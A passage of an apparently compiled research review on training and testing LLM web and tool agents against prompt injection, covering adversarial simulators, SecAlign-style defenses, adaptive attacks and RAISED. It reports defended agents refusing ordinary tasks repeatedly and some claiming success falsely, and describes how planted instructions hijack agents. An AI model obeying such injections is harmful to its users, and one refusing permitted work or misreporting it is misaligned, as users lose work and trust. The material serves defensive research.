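Even when the search set includes attacks, an optimizer can learn to recognize those particular attacks. One EvoSafeHarness search produced a privacy check that applied only to two tools, identified by name, so an equivalent tool with another name would have bypassed it. To prevent this, EvoSafeHarness has a second language model review each harness before testing. This reviewer does not see the search tasks and looks for rules that an attacker could evade by renaming a file or rephrasing an instruction. Without the reviewer, harnesses scored at least as well on the search tasks but an average of 19.5 points lower on held-out tasks.

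On AgentDojo, EvoSafeHarness cut the attack success rate from 27.4% to zero and raised task completion from 71.5% to 82.8%. The search and the final test used different tasks but the same family of attacks, so this result is weak evidence that the harness would stop new kinds of attack. The same harness stopped every attack on AgentDyn, whose tools were not used in the search, and completed 75.0% of the tasks.

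Li and colleagues ran an adaptive test on a different benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, with a harness built for the model GLM-5.2. A language model rewrote each injection after seeing the agent's response. Attack success rose from 10.7% with the original attacks to 17.9% after up to 16 attempts per task. The sample seems to have been small, since these rates would match three and five successes on 28 tasks.

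## A web agent trained in a simulated web, first without attacks and then with them

*AdvSim2Real* measures how clean training affects an agent under prompt injection, on many more tasks than Ahamed's five. The researchers trained a small web agent on generated clean tasks, tested it with and without planted instructions, then trained it on attacked tasks and tested it again. Clean training alone raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 48.07% to 54.34%, and training on attacked tasks raised it to 57.48%. The agent may have become harder to mislead, or it may only have become better at its tasks.

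### Pages written by a world model

All of the training took place inside a world model, a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. When the agent clicks a button, the world model writes the next page, with no real website behind it. The researchers used WebWorld-14B, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained it on about a million records of browsing, mostly from real websites. Some records came from programs that clicked at random, and others from agents that explored a site or carried out a task. Practice in the simulator can carry over to other environments. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters rose from 15.1% to 24.3% on the WebArena benchmark after training on 8,000 simulated runs. *DynaWeb* (2026) also reports gains on web benchmarks after reinforcement learning on imagined pages.

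A world model suits training agents against attackers because nobody has to build a website for each new task or attack. The model can write a page for any task and, on request, add a planted notice in the style of that page. It tends to soften or drop implausible requested changes, such as removing the whole site.

Xiao and colleagues warn that the simulator produces overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action, so an agent that enters a malformed command may see a page on which the command worked. They also filtered out websites with unsafe content, so the simulator has probably learned little about openly hostile pages.

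The test consists of 150 form-filling tasks, such as finding the cheapest item that meets several conditions and entering it in an order form. Each page contains the records and rules that determine the answer, along with two fields that the agent must leave alone and two buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all", that it must never press. The agent is Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and it has 12 actions per task. A larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the record of each run and judges whether the agent completed the task. In one example, a planted notice orders the agent to press "Reset all". The untrained agent obeys and fails, while the fully trained one ignores the notice and finishes the form.

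### Tasks the agent solves about half the time

In the clean stage, a second copy of the 4-billion-parameter model writes the training tasks, each with a goal and a starting page. The agent attempts every task six times. If p is the share of attempts that the judge accepts, the task writer earns

q(p) = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The task writer earns the maximum reward of 1 for a task that the agent solves in three of six attempts (p = 0.5). Two successes give p = 1/3 and a reward of 1 − 2 × 1/6 = 2/3, and five successes give a reward of 1/3. The reward is zero if the agent always or never solves the task. The researchers also subtract a penalty for tasks that resemble others in the same batch, because otherwise the task writer could repeat one good idea. After each update of the task writer, the agent trains on a new set of tasks from it, and the cycle runs three times.

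The task writer's reward follows from how the agent learns. The agent's training is based on Group Relative Policy Optimization, so it learns nothing from a task if all six attempts succeed or all six fail. Half-solved tasks give the most contrast, and as the agent improves, the task writer has to produce harder ones to keep its reward. Even so, in the agent's first update in one recorded run, 178 of 300 groups of attempts had identical rewards and so contributed nothing.

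Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, introduced this reward for mathematics questions and gave a theoretical argument for it. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and an optimal one. They cite a lower bound,

D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²),

where β sets how strongly training is regularized. The numerator is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.14 at p = 5/6, and zero when the model always or never succeeds. The bound guarantees that a half-solved task leaves something to learn. It doesn't show that an unsolved task leaves nothing, only that this kind of training cannot get at it.

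Adaptive curricula of this kind can also break down. The models that Huang and colleagues trained improved at first and then got worse, the smallest after one round and a 4-billion-parameter one after three. The models produced their own answer key by majority vote, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the questions became harder. The researchers doubt that wrong answers were the main cause, because the smallest model began to decline while about 71% of its answers were still correct. They suspect that training only on self-generated data also narrows what a model produces. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to prevent this by showing the task writer human examples. *AdvSim2Real* uses a separate judge instead of a majority vote, and its agent did not collapse within three rounds.

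Another objection is that the reward measures only difficulty. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that it captures how confused the model is, not whether a problem calls for tools or would teach the model to use them. *Agent0* (2025) therefore also rewards its task writer according to how often the agent uses a tool. The same objection applies to attacks. A page with a hostile notice that fooled the agent half the time would earn full reward, but so would a clean task with arithmetic that the agent got wrong half the time, so the reward doesn't particularly favor writing attacks. The researchers report that the agent encountered no injections during the clean stage.

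### An adversary rewarded for success flips

In the stage with attacks, the task writer stops learning and a third copy of the model becomes the adversary. It receives the goal and the starting page, then proposes an instruction to plant and the step at which the world model should add it.

Rewarding the adversary for every failed run would be a mistake, because the agent often fails without any help. The researchers reward only what they call a success flip. They first save several clean runs of each task. They then replay each run up to the chosen step, have the world model add the injection to the next page, and let the agent continue. The adversary's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

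R = Σ_i c_i f_i / Σ_i c_i,

where c_i is 1 if run i succeeded without the injection, and f_i is 1 if the injected text appeared on the page and the continued run failed. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of six clean runs and the injection spoils three of those four. The adversary earns 3/4. The two runs that had failed anyway do not count, and a task with no clean success drops out altogether.

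The adversary can still earn reward without deceiving the agent, either because the continued run fails by chance or because the world model removes a button the task needs while adding the notice. The researchers do not check whether the task remains possible. An impossible task teaches the agent little, since all its attempts fail.

The target training mixture is half new attacks, a quarter attacks from earlier rounds and a quarter clean tasks, so the attacked share λ is about 0.75. The old attacks are meant to keep the agent from forgetting how to resist them. A run that the judge accepts as successful earns 1, even if the agent also carried out the action the attacker wanted. A failed run earns 0 if the agent avoided that action and −1 if it did not. Obeying the attacker therefore lowers the reward only when the judge rejects the run.

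### Completion after each stage

The next table gives the main results, all judged inside the simulator. Completion under attack is averaged over three versions of the adversary, saved after successive rounds of the attacked stage. The last two columns give the difference between clean and attacked completion, and the share of clean completion that the agent kept under attack. The table also includes an agent that skipped the clean stage and a larger Qwen model with none of this training.

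| Agent | Clean completion | Completion under attack | Gap in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 26.82 | 64% |
| 4B, after clean training | 79.33% | 54.34% | 24.99 | 68% |
| 4B, after clean and then attacked training | 81.33% | 57.48% | 23.85 | 71% |
| 4B, after attacked training only | 76.67% | 57.04% | 19.63 | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 78.22% | 56.96% | 21.26 | 73% |

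In the main sequence, task completion under attack rose by 9.41 points, of which 6.27 came from clean training. This is direct evidence that training without attacks doesn't necessarily make an agent do worse under attack. Of the three possible effects of clean training, the result looks most like improvement through competence.

Completion under attack did not closely follow clean completion from round to round. It reached 54.74% after the first clean round and then stayed level, while clean completion ended slightly higher. The first round with attacks lowered both scores, to 53.70% under attack and 77.33% without. An evaluation at that point would have made training on attacks look harmful, but two more rounds raised both scores.

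The gain from training with attacks is also less certain than the gain from training without them. Each figure averages three test runs of one trained agent. Across those runs, the average under attack for the agent trained without attacks had a standard deviation of 2.93 points, nearly as large as the 3.14 points that training with attacks added. The researchers trained the main sequence only once, so the results also don't show how much the outcome would vary if the training were repeated.

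Most of the 3.14-point gain came from the first version of the adversary. The agent gained 5.78 points against that version, 2.54 against the second and 1.11 against the third. This may be because the agent had more practice with the first version's attacks, which could stay in the training mixture for all three rounds, while the third version's attacks appeared only in the last round.

### Competence or resistance

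The gap narrowed by 1.83 points after clean training and by a further 1.14 after training with attacks. A narrower gap suggests that attacks did less damage, but the gap also depends partly on the initial clean completion rate, so it helps to measure the share of clean completion that the agent kept under attack. If that share had stayed at 64%, better clean performance alone would have raised completion under attack from 48.07% to about 50.9% after the clean stage. The remaining 3.4 points came from the agent keeping a larger share.

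That smaller loss may have come from the agent wasting fewer actions, which left it more of its 12 to recover from a distraction, rather than from learning to distrust planted instructions. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model did about as well under attack as the fully trained smaller one, which gives this explanation some support. But the larger model's developers may also have given it more effective safety training, so its score can't be attributed to skill alone.

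The gap in the table is smaller than the damage done by an actual attack, because the adversary could choose to wait and requested an injection in only 67% to 81% of runs, depending on the version. In the runs with a request, the untrained agent completed 41.75% of tasks, the clean-trained agent 46.50% and the fully trained agent 49.45%. Clean training therefore added 4.75 points under attack and 4.44 without, as one would expect if the agent had mainly become better at the tasks. Training with attacks added another 2.95 points under attack and 2.00 without. The comparison is rough, since the adversary decided which runs to attack and may have preferred certain pages.

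It is also unclear what the agent saw in those runs. The exact text that the learned adversaries requested appeared on the page in fewer than 0.5% of their runs, though the world model may have reworded it. The requests evidently changed something, because the agent completed tasks much less often when an adversary had requested an injection. But some failures may have come from damaged pages, where resisting attacks would not help.

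Other failures had little to do with obedience. Across the 4-billion-parameter agents in the main sequence, 29.1% of paired runs changed from success without an attack to failure with one. In 13.4% of these changes, the agent took the same actions both times and only its closing message differed. For instance, the world model might respond to a correct submission with a notice that it was blocked, the agent would report this to the user, and the judge would record a failure. Chance also played a part, since about a quarter of the runs that failed without an attack succeeded with one.

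Completion is also an incomplete measure of security. The attacker's main aim here is to stop the task, so a completed task means that this aim failed. But the researchers did not measure whether the attacker got the agent to perform a particular action, so a run in which the agent served both the user and the attacker could count as a success. *CoER* (2026), a paper on a related training method, also reports a measure equivalent to HARDE's Safe Success, which excludes such runs.

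### Skipping the clean stage

The researchers also trained an agent in the attacked stage alone, starting from the untrained model. It completed 76.67% of tasks without attacks, 4.67 points below the agent trained in both stages, and 57.04% under attack, only 0.44 points below. The difference under attack changed sign from round to round, and after the second round the agent without the clean stage was half a point ahead.

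Training without attacks therefore raised task completion under attack when it was the only training, but added almost nothing when training with attacks followed. Its lasting benefit was higher completion when there were no attacks. The agent that skipped this stage kept the largest share of its attack-free performance when attacked, 74%, but it completed fewer tasks without attacks, and slightly fewer under attack, than the agent that kept 71%. A developer who compared the two only by the share kept would choose the worse agent.

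The comparison is complicated because the experiment did not match the amount of training, and the agent that skipped the clean stage got different tasks, since its task writer had skipped that stage too. The test also used adversaries that had trained against the agent that went through the clean stage. That may have made them better at exploiting that agent's weaknesses, but it also gave the agent practice against their attacks.

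The experiment also lacks an agent that received three more rounds of clean training in place of the attacked stage, so some of the final 3.14 points could come from more practice rather than from the attacks. The attacked stage raised clean completion too, which makes this plausible.

### An adversary from outside the training

The learned adversaries were small models that had helped train the agent. For a harder test, the researchers used Kimi-K3, a much stronger commercial model that had no role in training. Kimi-K3 read each page and the agent's next action, and could plant one instruction per run.

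Against Kimi-K3, the untrained agent completed 23.00% of the tasks, less than half its score against the learned adversaries. The fully trained agent completed 30.72%, a relative gain of about a third. The agent had made most of this gain by the end of the first training round with attacks, when it completed 29.67%. Kimi-K3 requested injections in at least 95% of runs, and the requested text appeared on the page in 72% to 81%, so these results are better evidence about visible attacks than those from the learned adversaries.

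The agent's completion rate under attack rose from 31% to 38% of its rate without attacks. Had that share stayed at 31%, better performance without attacks would have added only about 2 of the 7.72 points, so the agent lost proportionally less to an attacker it had not encountered in training. Part of the improvement may again have come from working more efficiently. The untrained agent used up its 12 actions without sending a final message in 28.3% of these runs, compared with 14.0% to 15.4% for the agents that had trained on attacks.

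The researchers did not run this test on the agent with only clean training or the agent that skipped clean training, so it is unknown how much of the gain against Kimi-K3 needed attacks in the training data. Testing the agent with only clean training would be cheap, since the calls to Kimi-K3 and the judge cost under $40 for the whole evaluation.

Even the fully trained agent lost about 50 points when an attacker planted a single instruction in each run. The attacker did not learn from one run to the next.

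### The same tasks in a real browser

To check that the agent had learned real skills in the clean stage, the researchers ran the same 150 tasks in a Chromium browser, without attacks or the world model. Code checked each submitted form, and a run succeeded only if every value was right, the protected fields were unchanged and the forbidden buttons were untouched. The untrained agent succeeded in 25.56% of runs and the clean-trained agent in 44.44%. The share of correct field values rose from 52.50% to 73.24%.

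The gain of almost 19 points is much larger than the 4.44 points measured in the simulator. The agent mainly learned to finish the task. It failed to submit the form in 16.2% of runs before training and 2.0% after. Runs that used all 12 actions fell from 96 to 13 out of 450. This makes it more plausible that training without attacks helps the agent under attack by leaving it more time, though the browser test included no attacks.

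The simulator was also more lenient than the browser. For the agent trained only on tasks without attacks, 36.4% of paired runs succeeded in the simulator but failed in the browser, and only 1.6% did the reverse. On tasks that required finding the cheapest option under several conditions, no agent ever passed the browser check, although the judge had accepted 40% to 58% of the simulated runs. The browser sometimes rejected commands that the world model had accepted, but few runs failed for that reason alone. Wrong values in the submitted form were much more common.

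Some errors came from the judge. In one training task, it accepted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct answer was 21,042. The researchers picked out such cases by hand, so they do not know how common these errors are.

The agents that had trained on attacks never ran in the browser, and no browser run contained an injection. Every result under attack therefore comes from a language model judging pages that another language model wrote. These judgments probably overstate how many tasks each agent could complete on a real site. The differences between agents may be more reliable, since all of them were tested with the same simulator and judge, but this is only assumed for the attacked runs.

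### A similar experiment that counted leaks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, measured how often attacks succeeded as well as how often the agent completed its tasks. They gave a web agent made-up private details, such as a password, and trained an adversary to plant instructions that would make the agent reveal them. Their method, ARLAS, trains the agent and the adversary together, an approach that OpenAI has since used at a much larger scale. For comparison, they trained another agent only to complete its tasks.

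Task training alone raised the completion rate of Gemma3 12B, an open model from Google, from 38% to 59% without attacks and from 15% to 26% against the strongest adversary. But the average attack success rate across all the adversaries stayed at 19%, so the agent was no less likely to leak the user's details.

This result weakens the case for measuring resistance by the share of clean performance an agent keeps under attack. Against the strongest adversary, that share rose from 39% to 44% while average leakage did not change. A leak ends the run in this experiment, so the extra completed tasks probably came from runs that would otherwise have failed for ordinary reasons. Completion under attack could have risen in the same way during the clean stage of *AdvSim2Real*.

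The unchanged leakage did not carry over to other kinds of work. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents on AgentDojo, whose tasks and attacks differ from those in training, the agent trained only on task completion obeyed the attacker in 8.0% of cases, up from 6.3% before training, and its task success under attack fell from 24.4% to 21.4%. The agent trained with ARLAS obeyed in 5.4% of cases and completed 25.8% of tasks under attack. These differences are small, but they suggest that clean training may help under attack only on work that resembles the training tasks.

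## Injected examples mixed into tool-use data, from templates and from the model itself

The adversaries in *AdvSim2Real* and ARLAS learned their attacks by trial and error, which takes an environment and many runs. Three related defenses, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, create attacked examples with less work by inserting an instruction that doesn't belong into an ordinary training example. They block most static attacks, but some versions left agents unable to do ordinary work. Later experiments suggest that much of this loss of ability depends on the harmless part of the training data.

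### Attacks borrowed from other examples

StruQ puts the user's request in one message and outside content, such as an email or web page, in another, and the software marks which is which. The marking has no effect until the model learns what it means, so StruQ fine-tunes the model on examples in which the outside content contains a stray instruction and the target answer ignores it.

SecAlign keeps the separate messages but shows the model two answers to each example, a good one and a bad one. *Meta-SecAlign* illustrates this with a user who asks for a recipe for a given dish, where the outside content is the word "Omelette". A program picks another example at random, here a question about the origins of yoga, and adds it after "Omelette". The good answer is an omelette recipe and the bad one is about yoga. Neither answer is harmful, and the example involves no tools. The developers rely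 on the training carrying over, so that a model that learns to ignore the yoga question will also ignore an email telling it to forward private messages.

Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Let x be the attacked input, y₊ the good answer, y₋ the bad one, π_θ the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( π_θ(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) ] ),

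where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the recipe becomes twice as likely and the yoga answer half as likely, the bracket equals log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. It would fall by the same amount if the recipe became half as likely and the yoga answer eight times less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a model can improve its score while becoming less likely to give the good one.

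### A shortcut that left the agent silent

The original SecAlign paper reported almost no loss of utility. When *Meta-SecAlign* applied the method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to zero, but utility without attacks also fell, from 59.8% to 6.2%. Because the model completed so few tasks even without attacks, the zero is poor evidence that it resists them.

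The researchers traced much of the damage to the position of the inserted instructions. SecAlign always put them at the end of the outside content, so the model could do well in training by ignoring whichever instruction came last. When an agent starts a task, there is no outside content, so the last instruction is the user's own. In one example, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the defended model returns an empty reply.

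Meta-SecAlign, a recipe that other papers call SecAlign++, makes two changes. It places about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning of the outside content, and it takes both answers from the model being trained instead of from an old dataset. With both changes, the 70-billion-parameter model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.9% of cases. It completed 15.5% of tasks without the varied positions, and the same share with varied positions but answers from an early OpenAI model. With answers from GPT-5, a far better model, it completed 57.7%, and attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases. Fraser and colleagues similarly found that chat models lose less when they train on answers they wrote themselves.

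The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this Llama model, which before training often produced no usable tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop. On three other models, the recipe lowered AgentDojo utility by one or two points.

### Attackers that adapt

Training included no attacks that adapted to the model's defenses, and *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that strong adaptive attacks still work against the model. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Defenders are at a disadvantage because the defense is fixed by the time the attacker starts looking for a way around it. In *Meta-SecAlign*'s test on simple questions without tools, an attack that uses the model's gradients succeeded 47.1% of the time against the defended 70-billion-parameter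 model and 98.1% against the original.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that automatically optimized attacks on a defended model in AgentDojo succeeded in 21.88% of cases, while fixed templates succeeded in 0% to 3% against the same model. The 21.88% is 7 of 32 cases, all from the benchmark's hardest tasks, and its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 39%. Still, a developer who had tested only the templates would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

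### Agents that refuse before anything has happened

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that defensive training damages agents in ways that single-question tests miss. They ran undefended and defended models on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, allowing up to ten steps per task. There was no attacker, but they added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs. They analyzed the first step separately because the agent has seen only its instructions and the user's request at that point, so a failure there cannot be a reaction to a tool output. The table gives percentages of the 97 tasks.

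| Model | Valid first step | Refused at first step | Malformed first step | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 96.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7 | 8.2 | 69.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 97.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7 | 5.2 | 71.1 | 14.4 |
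| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In one example, a user asks the agent to find a quarterly report in a folder. The undefended Llama lists the files and finds it in two steps. The SecAlign version replies that it cannot work with file systems, although its instructions list the tools for doing so. The surrounding software treats the refusal as an error and prompts the agent again, and the agent keeps refusing until it reaches the ten-step limit. Li and Zhao call such chains cascade failures. A cascade can also begin later in a task. The SecAlign version of Mistral correctly looks up a bank balance, then declines nine times in a row to make the transfer the user requested.

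The StruQ version of Llama failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but ran out of steps in only 20%, so retrying must have worked in most of the tasks where it first failed. The completion figures also look too high. Completions and timeouts add up to 100% for every model, which would mean that no agent finished with a wrong answer. A Llama model almost nine times as large completed only 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks in the *Meta-SecAlign* experiments. Li and Zhao probably counted any task that the agent declared finished as complete.

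The choice of training examples may explain many of the refusals. In the original SecAlign data, the good answer does what the user asked. Li and Zhao built their own SecAlign data from agent tasks, and in the example they print, the user asks for a file's contents and the good answer is a refusal with a warning about suspicious instructions. A model trained on such examples learns to refuse as the safe choice. The official Meta-SecAlign model, trained on good answers that complete the user's task, took a valid first step in 94.8% of cases and finished almost as many tasks as the undefended Llama. The subtitle of Li and Zhao's paper, *Defense Training Breaks LLM Agents*, is too broad, because one of the three defenses did little harm.

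Li and Zhao also tested whether defended models react to particular words. They collected 61 harmless technical texts containing terms such as "override" or "bypass". The StruQ version of Llama refused 43 of them and the SecAlign version refused 15, while the undefended model refused none. The SecAlign version refused 14 of the 31 texts about security but only 1 of the 30 on other subjects. For example, it would help a user change a timeout setting but not turn off certificate checks on a test machine.

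The undefended Llama refused 82.7% of 289 attacks, compared with 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. This apparent loss of security is weak evidence, because Li and Zhao chose 160 of the attacks because undefended models refused them and defended ones did not. This selection alone could produce a drop of about 55 percentage points. They say the collection shows what kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are. Many of the attacks also come from the user, whom SecAlign assumes to be honest.

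A small independent experiment with another Mistral model, Mistral Nemo, shows that an agent can look secure because it does nothing. After preference training, the model's resistance to injected tool calls rose by 82 percentage points, but on 89 prompts with no injection it called a tool only once, compared with 65 times before training. A Llama model trained the same way also became much more resistant but still acted on every clean prompt.

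### When a tool output is right to give instructions

Even a defended agent that still uses its tools may have learned too simple a rule. In *RAISED* (October 2026), Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues describe agents that work normally until a tool output indicates the next step, then stop. For example, a user asks an agent to change an account password and finish without further help. The password tool returns a message that it has emailed a verification code. An undefended agent opens the inbox, reads the code and enters it. A defended agent asks the user for the code, although it has a tool for reading the inbox.

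The attacked part of the data has the same coverage problem. In SecAlign-style data, almost every instruction in the outside content is hostile, so an agent that ignores them all fits the examples as well as one that judges each instruction. Ignoring them all is simpler and carries no penalty in training. The difference appears only when the task requires following an instruction from a website, an error message or a colleague's note.

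Dhouib and colleagues collected seven such tasks for Google's Gemma-4-12B, four from AgentDojo and AgentDyn and three of their own. The undefended model completed all seven. The SecAlign++ version left four unfinished, and a version trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning left all seven unfinished, often while claiming success. The researchers chose these tasks to show the failure, so the counts do not indicate how often it happens. AgentDyn is a better guide to that because its tasks may include legitimate third-party instructions that the agent should follow. On AgentDyn, SecAlign++ reduced Gemma's clean utility from 61.7% to 45.6%.

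### Tasks and attacks written by the model itself

RAISED changes both the examples and the training objective to prevent this. A frozen copy of the model being defended generates all the data, in three separate roles.

The model first writes a small world consisting of some data, three to six tools in Python, a user's request and a program that checks whether the agent has met the request. Most requests need three to eight connected tool calls. The researchers steer the model toward tasks in which a tool output legitimately determines the next step. An output may reveal a step that the request did not mention, as with the verification code. An error message may identify the correct record, or an action that looks final may come back as pending and need a further step. For 30% of the tasks in which an output reveals a missing step, the researchers ask the model to word the genuine guidance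 like an injection, so that the agent cannot learn to reject instructions by their style.

Next, the model tries to solve its own task with the working tools. The researchers keep the task only if the check fails on the initial data and passes after the model's attempt. For questions that change no data, they verify the final answer instead.

In the third role, the model acts as the attacker. It receives one tool output from the successful run, an attacker's goal and the list of tools, and writes an instruction to plant in that output. It does not see the user's request or the rest of the solution, so it knows about as much as a real outsider would. If the attacker's goal needs an extra tool, the researchers include that tool in both the clean and the attacked version, so its presence does not reveal the attack. They repeat the whole process until they have 10,000 solved tasks for each model.

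### Keeping the clean prediction

In the training stage, a second copy of the model, the student, learns to make the same predictions with the planted instruction as the original model made without it. For each token i that the original wrote in its solution, the researchers store q_i, its probabilities for the next token given the clean history h_i. They then give the student either that history or the attacked version h̃_i, each about half the time, and minimize

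L(θ) = E_τ Σ_i D_KL( q_i ‖ p_θ(· | h′_i) ), where h′_i is h_i or h̃_i.

Here τ is a solved task, p_θ gives the student's probabilities, and D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The target q_i is the same in both cases. Training a model to match its own earlier predictions is called self-distillation.

Suppose that after the password tool's reply, the original model would open the inbox with probability 0.95, ask the user for the code with probability 0.04, and do something else with probability 0.01. In the attacked version, the same reply also contains an instruction to send the user's card details to a stranger. Before training, the student might open the inbox with probability 0.30, ask the user with 0.05 and obey the stranger with 0.65. Treating the choice as a single token, the loss is

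0.95 · log(0.95/0.30) + 0.04 · log(0.04/0.05) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.65) ≈ 1.04.

Suppose training made the student overcautious, so that it opened the inbox with probability 0.10, asked the user with 0.89 and obeyed the stranger with 0.01. The loss would rise to about 2.01, because the student has moved even further from the original behavior. A preference loss that compared only opening the inbox with obeying the stranger would instead fall, from 0.69 to about 0.55 with β = 0.1, because obeying the stranger became much less likely and opening the inbox only somewhat less likely. Preference training can therefore favor an agent that stops at the verification code.

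Under this loss, the clean examples mainly keep the student's behavior from drifting. The student starts as an exact copy of the original model, so it already matches the target on clean histories and learns almost entirely from the attacked examples. With an attacked share λ of zero, this method would leave the agent nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning on clean demonstrations removed much of the web and coding agents' caution.

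Dhouib and colleagues measured how far each kind of training shifts Gemma's predictions on 500 ordinary questions without tools or attacks. With the same 5,000 attacked examples, supervised fine-tuning shifted the predictions 44 times as far as self-distillation, and DPO shifted them 29 times as far. The researchers do not claim that this drift causes the loss of utility, and their experiment could not show that it does.

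### Results on three models

The table compares undefended models with versions trained with SecAlign++ and RAISED. The models are Gemma-4-12B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano with 30 billion parameters, and Qwen3.8-27B. Each cell gives clean utility, utility under attack and attack success rate as percentages. The results for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Model and defense | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
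|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 84.5 / 64.0 / 39.5 | 61.7 / 55.5 / 53.4 |
| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 77.3 / 74.8 / 1.1 | 45.6 / 46.2 / 1.0 |
| Gemma, RAISED | 83.5 / 80.5 / 1.0 | 60.0 / 55.5 / 1.6 |
| Nemotron, none | 48.5 / 39.9 / 11.7 | 25.0 / 19.6 / 17.6 |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++ | 50.2 / 47.7 / 4.0 | 22.2 / 20.7 / 7.8 |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 50.2 / 46.4 / 0.5 | 25.0 / 25.4 / 1.9 |
| Qwen, none | 88.7 / 80.0 / 5.8 | 66.7 / 64.8 / 4.2 |
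| Qwen, SecAlign++ | 88.7 / 84.2 / 1.9 | 70.0 / 67.0 / 1.5 |
| Qwen, RAISED | 87.3 / 84.1 / 0.9 | 68.3 / 65.1 / 0.1 |

RAISED does best on Gemma. It and SecAlign++ both stop nearly all the attacks there, but on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, Gemma completes about one fewer with RAISED and about seven fewer with SecAlign++. On AgentDyn, RAISED cuts attack success from 53.4% to 1.6% without changing utility under attack. The undefended Gemma must often have completed both the attacker's task and the user's in the same run, so blocking the attacks did not increase the number of user tasks it completed.

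The defended models were less willing to follow attacks, so incompetence does not explain their low attack success. In a separate check on 72 attacked AgentDojo cases, the undefended Gemma started the attacker's tool call in 62.5% of them, the SecAlign++ version in 13.9% and the RAISED version in 12.5%. Starting the call comes close to measuring willingness, which fell by about four fifths under either defense, though not to the 1% that the main results might suggest.

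RAISED has a smaller advantage on the other two models, Nemotron and Qwen. On both, SecAlign++ lost no AgentDojo utility and completed slightly more tasks under attack than RAISED did, although more attacks succeeded. Qwen was already hard to attack, and Spotlighting, a defense that needs no training, did about as well as training. Spotlighting puts markers around every tool output and tells the agent not to follow instructions inside them. With it, Qwen completed 89.7% of clean AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded in 0.9% of cases. On AgentDyn it completed 73.3%, more than either trained version. The same wording did not help Gemma, where attack success rose slightly to 43.9%. A developer with a capable model could reasonably try the prompt first.

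SecAlign++ can also improve performance on ordinary tasks. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks without attacks, Gemma scored 55.9% undefended, 61.5% with RAISED and 66.0% with SecAlign++. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that RAISED helps here because its training tasks also involve long chains of actions. That is doubtful, because the student learns only to reproduce the original model's predictions, and SecAlign++ gained more with training data that contain no tool calls. On Nemotron, however, RAISED lowered the score on ToolTalk, a benchmark of tool use in conversation, from 46.2% to 42.7%.

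In the main comparison, SecAlign++ also had about half as many training examples as RAISED. With the same number, its attack success rate on Nemotron fell to 0.7% on AgentDojo and 3.0% on AgentDyn, close to RAISED's. But the model's score on a test of short Python programs dropped from 64.6% to 13.4%, and its general knowledge score fell by more than five points. The researchers chose the shorter training to avoid this damage, which seems fair, but it made SecAlign++ look less secure than it can be.

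### Separating the examples from the objective

RAISED differs from SecAlign++ in both its data and its loss, so we cannot tell from the main results which change helps. Dhouib and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in experiments on Gemma. As an alternative to the model's own tasks, they took conversations from Glaive, a public synthetic dataset of tool calls, and planted an instruction from one conversation in a tool output of another. This applies SecAlign's borrowing method to tool use. Each cell in the next table gives clean utility and attack success rate, in percent.

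| Training data | Objective | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.5 / 39.5 | 61.7 / 53.4 |
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2 / 0.5 | 17.5 / 1.5 |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1 / 1.8 | 48.6 / 2.3 |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1 / 1.1 | 55.5 / 2.1 |
| Model's own tasks | DPO | 82.2 / 1.0 | 55.6 / 1.6 |
| Model's own tasks | Self-distillation | 83.5 / 1.0 | 60.0 / 1.6 |

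Every trained version stopped nearly all the attacks. Borrowed instructions worked almost as well as ones the model had written for the purpose, at least against the fixed attacks in these benchmarks. The versions differed in how much clean utility they lost. Supervised fine-tuning on Glaive's own answers lost by far the most, and the agent could then do fewer than a third of the AgentDyn tasks it could do before.

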